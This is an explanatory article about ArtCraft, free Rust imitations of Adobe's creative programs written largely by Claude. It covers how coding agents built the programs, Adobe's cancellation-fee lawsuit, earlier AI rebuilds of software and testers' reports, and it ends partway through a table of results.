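# ArtCraft: the free imitation of Adobe's creative software written with AI

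## What was released, by whom and why

ArtCraft is a collection of free programs that imitate the creative software of Adobe, the American company behind Photoshop. The programs are open source, so anyone may read, change and share their code under a licence. Brandon Thomas, a software developer in Atlanta, had Anthropic's AI model Claude Opus 5.5 write most of the code. Thomas runs a company, also called ArtCraft, that sells access to AI models that make images and video.

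The project became news on the evening of 7 October 2026, when Pearl (2026) reported in *Someone Vibe Coded a Free Knockoff of Adobe Creative Suite*, on the technology site Gizmodo, that Thomas had put imitations of seven Adobe programs on GitHub, a site where developers store and share code. Thomas had already advertised them on the discussion site Reddit, writing that AI had helped him "recreate 7 of the top Adobe apps". For the three-minute article, Pearl tried only the Photoshop imitation and found it janky but partly working. Pearl also repeated Thomas's warning that the programs were in early alpha, meaning they were test releases known by their makers to be incomplete and faulty.

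### The seven programs

Adobe sells its creative programs as a subscription bundle called Creative Cloud. Thomas picked seven of the best known to copy, and gave most of the copies names that hint at what they do.

| ArtCraft program | Adobe program | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| PhotoCraft | Photoshop | Editing photographs and other images made of pixels |
| VectorCraft | Illustrator | Drawing logos, icons and posters from lines and curves that stay sharp at any size |
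| FilmCraft | Premiere | Cutting and assembling video |
| LightCraft | Lightroom | Sorting a photo library and developing raw files, the unprocessed sensor data from a camera |
| PdfCraft (at first PrintCraft) | Acrobat Pro | Reading, combining, splitting and protecting PDF documents |
| EffectCraft | After Effects | Making animated titles and visual effects |
| DesignCraft | InDesign | Laying out the pages of magazines, books and brochures |

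The Acrobat imitation is now called PdfCraft, but it was earlier called PrintCraft. Pearl and several other journalists used PrintCraft in the first days, and it was also the program's name on GitHub. On 8 October, Ernie Smith linked to the program on the company's website as "pdfcraft" in Tedium's *What ArtCraft's Vibe-Coded Apps Say About Adobe* (2026). Popular AI's *ArtCraft review* (2026) used PdfCraft five days later, and so does the company's home page, ArtCraft's *Capable open source tools*.

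All seven run on macOS, Windows and Linux, according to *Dev Uses AI To Build Clones Of Photoshop And Entire Adobe Suite* (Leong, 2026). Adobe has never officially supported Linux, a free operating system, so the copies give Linux users tools that a Creative Cloud subscription could not. By November, ArtCraft also listed browser versions of all of them except FilmCraft.

Free image editors existed long before ArtCraft. GIMP is open source but has its own layout, while Photopea, which runs in a browser, closely resembles Photoshop. Thomas also copied the layout of Adobe's screens for all seven programs, including the panels, the menus and the position of commands. ArtCraft advertises PhotoCraft as "the open-source image editor you already know how to use". That matters to working designers, who stay with Adobe in large part because they have spent years learning Photoshop. In *AI is fomenting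 an open-source retaliation*, an explainer for the magazine The Week, Rao (2026) contrasts ArtCraft with many of the older free alternatives, which have different layouts and take time to learn.

The copies differ from the originals in some ways. ArtCraft says LightCraft needs no account or cloud connection and sends no usage data back to the company. In *Adobe in Trouble After Someone Reverse Engineered Adobe Creative Suite*, an article for the news site Futurism, Wilkins (2026) adds that the programs have many AI features of their own. Users can ignore these features, but anyone hoping for the Photoshop of fifteen years ago will still encounter some prompt windows.

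### Vibe coding

Pearl's headline refers to vibe coding, which means making software by telling an AI model what is wanted and judging the result mostly by running it, with little reading of the code. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher and a co-founder of OpenAI, coined the term in a post on the social network X in February 2025. He described programmers accepting whatever the model writes, pasting error messages back in without comment and more or less forgetting that the code exists. He thought this suited "throwaway weekend projects".

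A replacement for Photoshop is much larger than a weekend project, but the meaning of "vibe coding" has broadened since the term was coined. Journalists now use it for almost any program that an AI model wrote, however carefully a person checked the result. Thomas dislikes the label, or at least the laziness it implies. In the Reddit announcement that Pearl quotes, he insisted that he was "not just some casual vibe coder". Whether the label fits depends on how much of the code anyone at ArtCraft has read.

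### Thomas and the ArtCraft team

Most of what the press reported about Thomas's career comes from Thomas himself. In the same announcement he said he had 15 years in the industry, working on robotics, optics and payment systems that moved billions of dollars a day. He called the payment systems "six-nines", meaning that they work 99.9999 per cent of the time and may fail for about half a minute a year. TechSpot's *Software is over* (8 October) says that roughly ten of the 15 years involved Rust, the programming language of all seven copies. Rust's compiler, which turns code into a working program, rejects many common memory-handling mistakes before the program runs.

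This background matters for the quality of the programs, because someone who has written Rust for a decade can at least recognise bad Rust written by a model. *AI Developer Behind Free Photoshop Clones Now Takes On Microsoft Office* (Harper, 2026) took Thomas's experience as a good sign for the project's future. It is a modest sign, because experience helps only with code that an experienced person reads, and an AI model can write far more in a week than anyone can read.

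Thomas told Reddit readers that the project had a team behind it and that he would not abandon it after the launch, as TechSpot noted. Wilkins described a four-person team in Atlanta, which includes Michael Caffrey, a co-founder of ArtCraft who spoke to Futurism and whom Rao quotes. Early coverage, however, presented Thomas as working alone. Leong called him a "lone developer", and Tom's Hardware ran the headline *Solo developer rebuilds Adobe Creative Suite in Rust using Claude*. Thomas had encouraged this impression by writing in the first person.

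These accounts are compatible. Thomas made the public announcements, and Harper calls him the "primary developer", which is consistent both with headlines that credit him alone and with his having colleagues. gen-ai.news' *AI Ambition* (2026), a short item from a news aggregator, gives his title as chief executive. Thomas therefore seems to have directed most of the AI's work, while a small company released the result under its own name. It is unclear how much of the programming Caffrey and the other two did.

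Caffrey and Thomas also gave different reasons for the release. Caffrey said the team was "shocked by how well they actually worked internally" and so decided to publish the code. On this account, the programs began as internal tools or an experiment. Leong quotes Thomas as saying he had run into Adobe's "dark pattern" of a cancellation fee "one too many times". A dark pattern is a design that steers people into a choice they would not knowingly make, such as a cancel button that is hard to find. The two reasons are compatible, and there is also a commercial one, because free programs with a large following can bring customers to ArtCraft's paid AI services.

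### Adobe's subscriptions and the lawsuit

For most of its history, Adobe sold software in boxes. A customer paid once for a version of Photoshop, or of the Creative Suite bundle, and could use it for as long as a computer would run it. Upgrades cost extra, and many people skipped them. Adobe began offering the same programs by subscription in 2012, under the name Creative Cloud, and announced in May 2013 that it would develop no further versions of Creative Suite.

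Customers who stop paying for a subscription lose the programs, and with them the easiest way to open their own old work. Smith, who had been on good terms with Adobe for years, says the ArtCraft copies might open files that he otherwise cannot open without a Creative Cloud subscription. He also complains of repeated price rises and of plans that seemed to him to favour companies buying hundreds of licences. Wilkins adds that the switch to subscriptions ended true offline use.

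Occasional users lost most from the change to subscriptions. Pearl wants Photoshop about twice a year, to make invitations to children's birthday parties, and cannot justify a monthly payment for that. A studio that uses the program all day may well find the subscription reasonable, since it includes every new version. Both kinds of user were among those who applauded ArtCraft's release out of anger at Adobe, and much of that anger was about what happened when they tried to cancel.

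Adobe charged a fee for ending certain annual plans early, which TechSpot puts at half of the remaining payments. A customer who signed up for a year at $60 a month and canceled after four months would have eight payments left, worth $480, and would owe a $240 fee. The arrangement is harsher than it sounds because anyone who doesn't read the terms could mistake a year's contract with monthly bills for a month-to-month plan.

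In June 2024 the US government sued Adobe, alleging that it had hidden its termination fee and made subscriptions needlessly difficult to cancel. The government sued under the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act of 2010, which requires companies that sell subscriptions online to state the terms clearly, get the customer's informed consent and provide a simple way to stop the charges. Adobe replied that its terms were transparent and its cancellation process straightforward.

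The two sides settled in March 2026 for $150 million. TechSpot reports that half was civil penalties and half was free services for customers. Adobe also agreed to disclose its fees more clearly and make cancelling easier, and the deal came with a court injunction. Adobe continued to deny any wrongdoing, and the government's allegations were never tested at trial.

Thomas released his programs about half a year later. The settlement terms that TechSpot describes cover how Adobe tells customers about the fee, so Adobe could still charge it. The terms would have done little for someone who had already paid it more than once.

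### From the first release to late November 2026

PhotoCraft appeared on GitHub in the week before Pearl's article, so at the very end of September or in the first days of October. Thomas then promoted the programs in several Reddit forums, including one for people who build and sell software as a service (SaaS), meaning programs sold by subscription. In another, for Creative Cloud users, an account named "ai_art_is_art" posted the links. According to Tom's Hardware, that post was gone by 8 October, but a comment linking to the code remained.

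The Reddit posts promised that the copies would match Adobe's programs completely within a month. Thomas was more careful on Hacker News, a discussion site popular in the software industry, where he wrote that the programs were "not anywhere close to ready", invited other developers to contribute and offered to pay people who found bugs. InfoQ's *Developer behind the AI-Built Adobe Clones Says They Are "Not Anywhere Close to Ready"* (2026), published later in October, puts the Reddit promotion before the Hacker News statement. Both came before Pearl's article, which quotes from both sites.

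TechSpot, HotHardware, Tom's Hardware, Futurism and Tedium followed within a day, publishing articles on 8 October. TechSpot drew on a report by the news site Ars Technica and took its headline from Thomas's statement that "software is over".

ArtCraft had meanwhile added programs similar to those in Microsoft Office, Harper reported on 13 October. The company's website lists WordCraft for word processing, GridCraft for spreadsheets and DeckCraft for presentations. *ArtCraft Review* (2026), published on the personal blog McHenry's Lair on 12 October, had already discussed whether the suite was an alternative to Microsoft as well as Adobe. *AI just built fully working clones of Photoshop* (Harris, 2026), published by Digital Camera World on 13 October, showed the icons of 13 ArtCraft programs, whereas Pearl had counted seven programs on 7 October.

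Within two weeks of its first release, the four-person company had introduced a second family of office and creative software, which no firm of that size could have done by writing the code by hand. Some of the additional programs may have been under way before the first seven came out, and an icon does not show that a program works.

By mid-November Thomas was presenting the Photoshop copy as a proof of concept. The larger aim was to "rebuild everything", in the words of a gen-ai.news headline of 12 November, including basic software on which the internet runs. By 21 November ArtCraft's website listed 17 programs. The newer ones included AniCraft for two-dimensional animation, SoundCraft for recording and mixing audio, CADCraft for technical drawing, and FigCraft, an imitation of the interface-design program Figma. The company had also released a launcher, which installs the other programs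 and keeps them up to date. The company still described PhotoCraft and PdfCraft as "early alpha" and the other five of the original seven programs as "in development".

In the third week of November, Thomas spoke at the AI Engineer Code Summit, a conference for developers who build with AI. *When rebuilding software gets cheap* (Neely, 2026), an essay dated 25 November, reports the talk and ArtCraft's claim that people were downloading its programs about 1.7 million times a day, and that the number was rising. Neely advises readers to treat the founder's numbers as the founder's own claims. That advice is sound here because downloads are a poor measure of how many users there are. One person who installs all 17 programs accounts for 17 downloads, and if the tally includes updates, a launcher that fetches every new version could add many more without any new users.

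## How the programs were written with AI

Thomas has described the work in his Reddit announcement, in comments on Hacker News and in a November talk, which the blogger Jan-Lukas Else shared in *How I cloned Adobe with AI* (2026). Two university researchers have since examined the programs' code histories, which record every saved change. The method and the amount of code are fairly clear from these sources, but the cost is not.

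### The division of work

Adobe does not release Photoshop's source code, the text its programmers wrote, so Thomas had to copy the program from the outside. According to *AI Cloned Adobe's Software* (2026), an article by Ardan Labs, a firm that trains programmers, the work relied on how Adobe's programs visibly behave and on whatever specifications were available. Ars Technica called this "AI-powered reverse engineering", a phrase that Rao repeats. Thomas prefers "clean room", which means rebuilding a program from a description of what it does, without having seen its code. The term also has a legal meaning, which lawyers developed with human programmers in mind rather than a model that has learned from much of the public internet.

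Claude wrote most of the code. The people at ArtCraft chose which programs to copy, which language to use and when to publish. They also decided to keep Adobe's layout and tried out the results. gen-ai.news describes the engineers' role as directing and refining what the model produced.

Thomas made a bolder claim in a Hacker News comment, which May (2026) quotes at length in *AI cloned Adobe's apps for free in design's Napster moment*: "I just one-shotted Photoshop. The whole thing." One-shotting a program means getting it from an AI model with a single instruction. That may be roughly true of the first version, because an agent can now work for hours on one instruction, but it is not true of PhotoCraft as a whole. Thomas himself said that the programs were not close to ready, and a large share of the later changes to the code were corrections.

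The team also had practice, as the company had already made a graphics program in Rust before anyone there asked Claude for a Photoshop in that language. The earlier program, also called ArtCraft, combines AI image and video models with 2D and 3D design tools. Its GitHub page dates from March 2022 and its code is mainly in Rust, according to ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects. In a launch post on hunted.space, the makers said that choosing Rust over Python, a more common language for AI software, had made the program "a lot more stable". It is unclear whether any of the old code went into the new programs.

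It is also unclear how many agents did the work. Pearl, May and TechSpot give no number. InfoQ reports that the project's roadmap measures the remaining work in agent-hours, so the team evidently plans around agents. By autumn 2026 a single person could run dozens of them. Rieseberg (2026), in *Made by mechanical means*, describes redesigning a personal website with roughly 60 threads of Claude, often working in parallel. A team rebuilding seven programs could have used far more agents, or a few for longer.

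### Time, code and cost

PHLEARN's *ArtCraft* (2026), an article on a Photoshop tutorial site, gave the development time as two weeks in its 15 October headline. Rupture Brief Tech's *Coding Agents Wrote ArtCraft's First Code Before Outsiders Took Over* (2026) reports a study by Dominik Sobania and Martin Briesch, of the German universities of Duisburg-Essen and Mainz, who examined the first 13 ArtCraft programs up to 13 November. All seven Adobe imitations have their first commit, or saved change, on 30 September or 1 October, about two weeks before PHLEARN's article, which could explain its figure.

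Development may have taken longer than those two weeks, since a developer can work privately for months and then publish everything as one first commit. Caffrey said the programs had worked surprisingly well "internally", so some version of them existed before the public one, but the public history doesn't show how long before. The same goes for the six programs that followed between 6 and 9 October.

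The amount of code is better documented. By mid-November the seven programs totaled about 3.5 million lines, an average of half a million each, including the tests that check the rest of the code. PhotoCraft and VectorCraft were the largest, at about 900,000 lines each, which leaves an average of roughly 340,000 for the other five. Line counts show how much code somebody will have to maintain, but they are a poor guide to what a program can do, since one programmer may need ten lines where another needs three.

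Thomas's agents did not write all of the code. Within six weeks, each of the seven programs had on average about 300 commit authors, the names under which people submit changes. Sobania and Briesch found that 70 popular GitHub projects from 2014 to 2020, before AI models wrote much code, took about three years to reach 300. Some of the speed must come from the publicity, and some from contributors having coding agents too. Between 30 and 40 per cent of the commits and pull requests (changes that a contributor proposes and a maintainer accepts or rejects) were bug fixes. The study does not establish who made the fixes or whether agents helped. New programs always need many fixes, so the share is not alarming by itself, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI made a Photoshop in one shot.

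The launch coverage by Pearl, May and TechSpot does not include a figure for what ArtCraft spent on Claude. AI companies charge by the token, a few characters of text, and agents use tokens both to read code and to write it. The bill therefore depends on how often the agents had to go back over their work, which cannot be determined from line counts.

### How an agent would write a feathered selection

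A coding agent is an AI model that can open and edit files and run programs, and that receives the result of each action before choosing the next. Feathering, one of Photoshop's older functions, is small enough to follow through the whole process. It softens the edge of a selection. A user draws around a face with the lasso tool, feathers the selection and pastes the face into another picture, where it blends in. Pearl did this in PhotoCraft to put the face of Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, on the Mona Lisa, which took about a minute.

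Inside an image editor, a selection is usually a mask: a grid with one number for every pixel, 1 where the pixel is selected and 0 where it is not. Feathering blurs the mask, so that the numbers rise gradually from 0 to 1 across the edge. When the user pastes the face, the program mixes the two pictures pixel by pixel:

result = m × new + (1 − m) × old

Here m is the number in the mask. Where m is ¼, the result is one quarter face and three quarters background.

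An agent that had to add this function would work roughly as follows.

1. It reads the goal, for example "add a Feather command to the Select menu, with a radius in pixels, that behaves as in Photoshop". It then searches the existing code for the place where the program stores selections, and for a similar command to use as a model.
2. It writes the code. A very simple blur replaces each number in the mask with half of itself plus a quarter of each neighbour. A row of 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 should then become 0, 0, ¼, ¾, 1, 1.
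3. It runs the compiler, which either produces a working program or lists the errors and the lines where they occur. The agent edits those lines and compiles again until the list is empty.
4. It runs tests, some of which it has written itself. One might check that the fade is symmetrical, so that the numbers on the two sides of the edge add up to 1. Suppose that they come out as 0.25 and 0.8125. The sum is 1.0625, and the test fails.
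5. It looks for the cause. In this case the code was overwriting the mask as it moved from left to right, so each average included a left-hand neighbour that the blur had already changed. The agent has the code write its results into a second, empty mask, and goes back to step 3.

A real feather works in two dimensions and over many more pixels, usually with bell-curve weights, but the loop is the same and can run many times without a person. The agent stops once the tests pass, so any fault the tests don't cover stays in the program.

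### What Rust adds

Any compiler reports errors that an agent can react to, and Rust's strict compiler reports more of them. Its best-known rule is that no part of a program may read or change a piece of data while another part is changing it.

Image editors can break this rule in many places. To blur a large picture quickly, a program cuts it into strips and gives one to each processor core. At the border between two strips, a core has to read pixels that the core working on the next strip may be changing at that moment, so the result depends on which core is faster. In C or C++, such a program compiles and usually works, but occasionally leaves a faint line across the picture. Rust's compiler rejects it unless the programmer has marked that code as exempt from the check.

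An experienced programmer might find the cause of the faint line after a few days. An agent would have trouble even noticing the line, because a test that passes nine times out of ten provides little evidence of a bug. A compiler error, by contrast, appears every time and identifies a line of code. The drawback is that large Rust programs compile slowly, and the agent may compile hundreds of times.

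However, the compiler cannot check whether the picture is right. The mistake in the worked example, overwriting the mask while blurring it, compiles in Rust when the code runs on a single core, and only the test caught it.

Rust is also part of the reason the programs are so small. Smith of Tedium found that they took up tens of megabytes, while comparable programs take hundreds and an installed copy of Photoshop takes gigabytes. Rust compiles to machine code that runs directly on the processor, so the programs need no large supporting software. Many modern desktop programs are built as web pages and include a complete web browser, which alone adds a hundred megabytes or more. Smith used AppImage files, a Linux format that packs a program into one compressed file, so the programs are somewhat larger once unpacked.

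Adobe's programs are larger mostly because they contain more. Photoshop comes with brushes, patterns, colour profiles, translations into many languages, AI models that run on the user's own computer and code accumulated over more than 35 years. PhotoCraft is small partly because it is well engineered and partly because it lacks things Photoshop has, so it will grow as it catches up.

### Adobe's programs as the specification

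Someone has to tell an agent what a new program should do, and that can be most of the work. *What a User Story Actually Costs in a Dark Code Factory* (Martin, 2026) describes a new application of 861,601 lines, about the size of PhotoCraft, built between March and July 2026. It took 696 user stories, about one for every 1,240 lines. A user story is a short description of something a user wants to do, and each one involves a decision about what the program is for.

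Adobe made those decisions for Photoshop long ago and wrote them down. The manual describes every command. Adobe has published a specification of PSD, Photoshop's file format, and PDF is an international standard. Thousands of books and video tutorials explain how to do particular jobs, and Claude probably met many of them in training. The short instruction "Make it work like Photoshop" can therefore stand in for a very long specification. It works for human contributors too, because three hundred strangers who all know Photoshop can improve PhotoCraft without first agreeing on what it should be.

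Developers can also use the original program to work out details that the manual leaves out. Adobe's documentation describes feathering as blurring the edge of a selection over a certain width, but it gives no formula for the fade. A developer can feather a straight edge by 10 pixels in Photoshop, read off the shades of grey and adjust the copy until its shades match. Programmers call a trusted program used in this way an oracle. An agent can use an oracle to create any number of tests without anyone working out the right answers by hand. In the posts that the press quotes, Thomas doesn't say whether ArtCraft's agents ran such comparisons or worked mainly from descriptions.

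Comparing a copy with the original, however, tests only the cases that somebody thinks of trying. Photoshop's Feather command has a checkbox that controls whether a selection also fades where it touches the edge of the picture. A copy tested only on selections in the middle of a picture could pass every comparison and still handle the edge wrongly. Mature programs contain thousands of such details, many added after customers complained.

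Comparing finished pictures also misses differences in how two programs behave while the user is editing. In PhotoCraft, Pearl had trouble with Free Transform, the command for stretching and turning part of an image. Pressing Escape did not exit the command, and then the change undid itself.

You can learn very little about a program's code from its output. Two versions of a blur may produce the same picture even if one is easy to extend and the other is so tangled that the next programmer will have to throw it away.

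### Three earlier rebuilds

Developers had used AI to rebuild well-known software several times before ArtCraft. Three cases from February 2026 differ in how much material from the original software the agents could use.

Andreas Kling, the founder of the web browser Ladybird, wanted to move the browser's JavaScript engine, which runs the small programs inside web pages, from C++ to Rust. He translated about 25,000 lines in two weeks with two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. He estimated that the work would have taken several months by hand. He chose the order of the work himself and steered the agents with hundreds of small prompts. The output of the old and new versions had to match byte for byte, and it did, with no new failures in more than 60,000 tests.

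Cloudflare, a company that runs much of the internet's infrastructure, used AI to rebuild Next.js, a popular toolkit for making websites. One engineer directed the AI and spent about $1,100 on tokens. After a week the copy, called vinext, covered 94 per cent of the functions that Next.js offers to programmers. Next.js is open source, so the engineer could reuse many of its tests and consult its code.

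Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, set 16 Claude agents to write a compiler for the programming language C without access to the internet. Over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, at a cost of just under $20,000, they produced 100,000 lines of Rust that could compile Linux. The agents had public collections of tests, and GCC, the standard free C compiler, served as a reference. When they began on Linux, they all hit the same fault at once and overwrote each other's repairs. Carlini then had GCC compile most of Linux and gave the new compiler only a random selection of the files. If the result failed, the fault lay somewhere in that selection, so each agent could look for a different fault.

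| Project | What the agents could check their work against | Result | Time | Spent on AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ladybird's JavaScript engine | Original code, its exact output and its tests | 25,000 lines | 2 weeks | Not stated |
| Cloudflare's vinext | Original code and its tests | 94% of Next.js's functions | 1 week | $1,100 |
| Carlini's C compiler | Public tests and GCC's output | 100,000 lines | 2 weeks | Just under $20,000 |
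| PhotoCraft | Photoshop's manual, file format and visible behaviour | 900,000 lines | 6 weeks in public | Not stated |

PhotoCraft is the largest of the four, and its agents had the least to check their work against. Adobe does not publish its tests, and it is harder to test with a script whether a brush feels right than whether a compiled program gives the correct sum. The three earlier cases support the general idea that agents do well with an existing program as their target, but they also suggest that an image editor is a harder target than one might expect of such a familiar kind of program.

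Carlini's compiler cost about 20 cents a line. At that rate, PhotoCraft would have cost roughly $180,000 and the seven programs together roughly $700,000. ArtCraft's true cost is probably much lower, because hundreds of outsiders contributed using tools they paid for themselves, and Carlini used an older model on an unusually exacting kind of program. Even the high estimate is tiny compared with what a commercial software company would pay programmers to write the same number of lines.

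### Ayende Rahien's objection

The developer Ayende Rahien, who works on the database RavenDB, looked at the same three projects some months before ArtCraft appeared and was unimpressed. Rahien's *The 'Million AI Monkeys' Hypothesis & Real-World Projects* answers a post by John Rush, who had predicted that AI would end open source because anyone could use it to rewrite a project and sell the result.

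Rahien accepts that models translate code well, and his own company uses them for it. But he sees nothing fundamentally new in the Ladybird case, since Microsoft's programming tools could already convert Java to C# in 2005. He calls the C compiler an impressive feat that nobody would want to use. The programs it produces run much more slowly than GCC's, and he thinks its worst problems are in its basic design, which a series of small repairs won't fix. He estimates that making it fit for real use would take about as much work as writing a compiler directly. Within days of vinext's announcement, people found several critical security holes in it, some of them copies of holes that the makers of Next.js had already fixed.

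Those copied holes are the best evidence for his view, because they show how an imitation can copy a program's features without the lessons its makers learned. Rahien's larger argument is that AI has made checking code a separate job from writing it. A programmer who writes a line by hand also thinks about whether it is correct, but an agent can produce 15,000 lines in minutes, which someone then has to check. Rahien considers a new line of code almost worthless until someone has reviewed it, and he values a line that has survived years of use far more than a new one, even a reviewed one.

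Rahien's argument is more persuasive about maintenance than about correctness. Kling did not need to read the agents' code to trust it, because the old and new engines gave identical output on tens of thousands of tests. Where a program's output can be compared with a reliable reference, a computer can do much of the checking that Rahien assigns to people. ArtCraft's position is weaker than Kling's, for the reasons already given, and its many bug fixes suggest that much of the checking happened after release. However, Rahien warned of programs that nobody understands or can maintain, and the ArtCraft programs attracted hundreds of contributors in six weeks, though it is unclear whether they will stay. His examples also come from models older than Opus 5.5, so his low opinion of the agents' designs may not apply to PhotoCraft, but somebody still needs to understand the code even when the models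 are better.

### Whether "vibe coding" fits

Most of the coverage calls ArtCraft vibe-coded. Salomons (2026), in *created clouds*, describes "a small team of vibe coding software developers", and Smith refers to clean-room techniques "in a vibe-coded environment". Thomas responds by citing his 15 years in the industry.

In Karpathy's original sense, vibe coding means forgetting that the code exists, and most of ArtCraft's code probably qualifies. Four people reading 300 lines an hour, forty hours a week, would need almost a year and a half to get through its 3.5 million lines, but they had only six weeks. However skilled Thomas is, he can have read only a small part of what the agents wrote.

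But an engineer can improve a program without reading all of its code. Choosing Rust gave the agents a strict compiler. Dividing a program into parts with clear boundaries keeps a fault in one from spreading to the others, and good tests determine when an agent may stop. These choices take experience, and they affect all the code written afterwards. In October 2025 the programmer Simon Willison proposed the name "vibe engineering" for work in which experienced developers let agents write the code but remain responsible for the result. Thomas says he works this way. Judging whether he has done it well would require examining the programs' structure and tests, not just his CV.

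Thomas has also undercut his own defence. In the comment about one-shotting Photoshop, he described a neighbour, a construction contractor with no software experience, who had made an app for elderly care and found users for it, and concluded, "Our career is worthless soon." If he is right, his 15 years in the industry are a weak reason to trust PhotoCraft.

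## What testers found when they used the programs

At least nine journalists and bloggers installed ArtCraft's programs and published the results. Eight published between 7 and 15 October 2026, within about two weeks of the programs' release, and the ninth on 30 November. PhotoCraft got the most attention. Simple jobs usually worked and harder ones exposed faults, but the testers disagreed about how much the faults mattered.

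### PhotoCraft

For his Gizmodo test on 7 October, Pearl edited one picture, the Mona Lisa. The one-minute job involved swapping the face, adjusting the brightness and correcting the colour, and he found every command where he expected it.

The tester had trouble only with Free Transform, which worked after a few more attempts for no reason he could identify. An intermittent fault is harder to tolerate than a missing command because the user cannot learn to avoid it. It is also harder to fix because a developer must first reproduce it.

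Even so, Pearl enjoyed PhotoCraft more than the free editors he normally uses. He finds Photopea fine for basic tasks and GIMP convoluted, while PhotoCraft felt like real Photoshop with glitches. His experience is a good guide for people who edit a picture a few times a year and already know where to find Photoshop's commands. Someone who has never used Photoshop would gain less from the similar layout.

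Ernie Smith tried the Linux version for Tedium and published his findings a day later. PhotoCraft detected his computer's separate graphics card right away, and he was editing an image within a couple of minutes. The program uses the graphics card to draw the picture on screen, according to its product page, ArtCraft's *PhotoCraft*. But Smith found the colour pickers (the panels for choosing a colour) and the secondary menu boxes rough.

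The blogger behind McHenry's Lair has used Photoshop semi-professionally for nearly 30 years and would probably have switched to Linux long ago if Photoshop ran on it. In a post of 12 October, the blogger found PhotoCraft 0.7.0 surprisingly familiar and compared its functions to those of Photoshop 2020. That is high praise for a program less than two weeks old, since many professionals earned their living with Photoshop 2020. But the comparison is about which functions PhotoCraft has, and the blogger had not checked every tool for reliability.

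The broadest test came from the newsletter Popular AI on 13 October. It covered the whole collection and confirmed that layers, masks and filters work. Popular AI considered PhotoCraft useful for basic and moderately difficult editing, but found it unreliable with complicated PSD files, Photoshop's own format, and thought its handling of PSD files was its biggest weakness for professionals. Designers and clients often exchange these files, which keep the parts of a picture separate so that a designer can change a poster's headline without altering the photograph behind it.

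ArtCraft's own figure looks much better. Its product page reports that 134 of 135 real-world test files "round-trip byte for byte", meaning that PhotoCraft can open and save them without changing a byte. Both findings can be true, because a program can pass this test by saving any part of a file it does not understand exactly as it found it. This is a sensible precaution, but passing the test does not prove that PhotoCraft displays those parts correctly or that the file will survive an edit.

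Popular AI warns that a program may display a file without preserving everything needed to edit it. Suppose a client sends a poster whose headline is editable text with a shadow, and a designer changes one word in PhotoCraft. The program then has to save the text and its shadow in a form that Photoshop can read. If it saves them as pixels instead, the poster will look right, but the client will no longer be able to correct a spelling mistake in the headline. Aaron Nace of PHLEARN installed PhotoCraft and LightCraft for an article dated 15 October, which he updated on 2 November. One of his main questions was whether the programs would open people's existing files.

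### LightCraft

Stephen Downes, a Canadian who writes a newsletter on learning and technology, tried LightCraft on 8 October. It could not import the raw files from his Nikon camera, so he had to edit the JPG versions, which he said was not really a substitute. A camera discards much of the sensor's data when it makes a JPG, which leaves a photographer less able to recover detail in a bright sky or a dark face. Developing raw files is a large part of what Lightroom is for, so this is one of the most serious faults that testers reported. Downes found the program's performance similar to other non-Adobe editors, such as Affinity.

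Sheelah Brennan, a fairly experienced Lightroom user, had better luck on a Mac seven weeks later. As Brennan (2026), in *Testing LightCraft*, reports, the command for importing photos from a folder did not work at first. After an update and a restart it did, and it accepted raw files from a Sony camera. Most of what followed was close to Lightroom:

- The controls for exposure, contrast and colour were very similar, and so was the command for copying edits from one photo to others.
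- After Brennan downloaded a database of lenses from within the program, LightCraft offered Lightroom's two familiar checkboxes for correcting lens distortion and removing the coloured fringes that lenses leave along sharp edges.
- LightCraft could save the edits to each picture in an XMP file, a small text file that Lightroom also uses for this purpose. Brennan did not try opening these files in Lightroom, which would have been a useful test for anyone planning to switch.
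- Exporting the finished pictures was fast.

The remaining complaints were small. Some keyboard shortcuts differed from Lightroom's, and the arrow keys did not move the sliders. Lightroom can show a photo's exposure settings on top of the picture, but LightCraft shows them in place of the editing panel. Brennan also disliked that exporting a photo a second time produced a copy with "-2" in its name, but then found a setting that changes this. The exported pictures had gone to an unexpected folder because Brennan had missed the setting for that too. A short test can make a program look worse than it is because the tester is still learning it.

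Brennan also liked a few of LightCraft's features. Users can tag photos while importing them, choose a light colour scheme and send exported pictures straight to Apple Photos. They can also install their own AI model to remove noise, the grainy speckle in pictures taken in poor light, although Brennan thought only very advanced users would bother. The post ends by calling LightCraft a promising competitor to Lightroom.

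The two tests do not show that LightCraft can now read raw files in general. Each camera maker has its own format, so Downes might still be unable to open his Nikon files even though Brennan succeeded with Sony ones. Brennan's trouble seems to have been with the import command as a whole, not with the format. Together the tests suggest that LightCraft already suits hobbyists whose cameras it supports, and that others may want to try a few of their own files first.

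### The other five programs

Popular AI rated VectorCraft among the strongest programs in the collection. It could handle ordinary drawing jobs if the user could deliver the result as a PDF, an SVG (an open format for line drawings) or another open format. That may not suit a freelance illustrator whose client asks for an Illustrator file. PdfCraft handled useful everyday PDF tasks.

DesignCraft did worse. When Smith first opened it, it did not detect the fonts on his computer, which a page-layout program needs. A few minutes later he downloaded an update that ArtCraft had just published, which solved the problem. DesignCraft also had no way to enter a hex code, six characters that specify a colour exactly. A company with its own shade of orange will usually have a code for it, and a designer who picks the colour by eye will only get close. PhotoCraft accepted hex codes, so the programs differed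 even in small functions they ought to share.

Smith could still imagine making a zine, a small home-made magazine, with the software. Popular AI, which tested DesignCraft with professional work in mind, was harsher. It concluded that DesignCraft and EffectCraft have many of the commands an Adobe user would look for but fail at a professional's central tasks in real use. In page layout, for example, the text of a long document runs from one page to the next, so a single mistake on page 3 can shift every line after it. Checking only whether the menus contain the right commands would not reveal this problem.

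FilmCraft has had the least thorough testing of the seven. The blogger at McHenry's Lair tried it but spent most of the time on PhotoCraft. Popular AI confirmed that the collection has working timelines, the strips where users of video and animation programs arrange their material. Joe Foley concluded in Creative Bloq's *I tried those free AI-coded Adobe Creative Cloud clones* (13 October) that ArtCraft could not yet replace Premiere or Photoshop. It is unclear from these reviews how well FilmCraft handles an hour of footage from several cameras, the sort of job people buy Premiere for. The ten programs that ArtCraft added after the original seven seem to have had even less outside testing.

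### Results by program

"Little tested" marks the programs for which testers have given little more than a general verdict.

| Program | What worked | What failed or fell short | Who tested it, in 2026 | Whom the results speak for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PhotoCraft | Cutting out and pasting a face, brightness and colour, layers, masks, filters, hex codes | Free Transform, rough colour pickers, complicated PSD files | Pearl (7 Oct), Tedium (8 Oct), McHenry's Lair (12 Oct), Popular AI and Creative Bloq (13 Oct) | Occasional users and hobbyists; professionals only as a warning |
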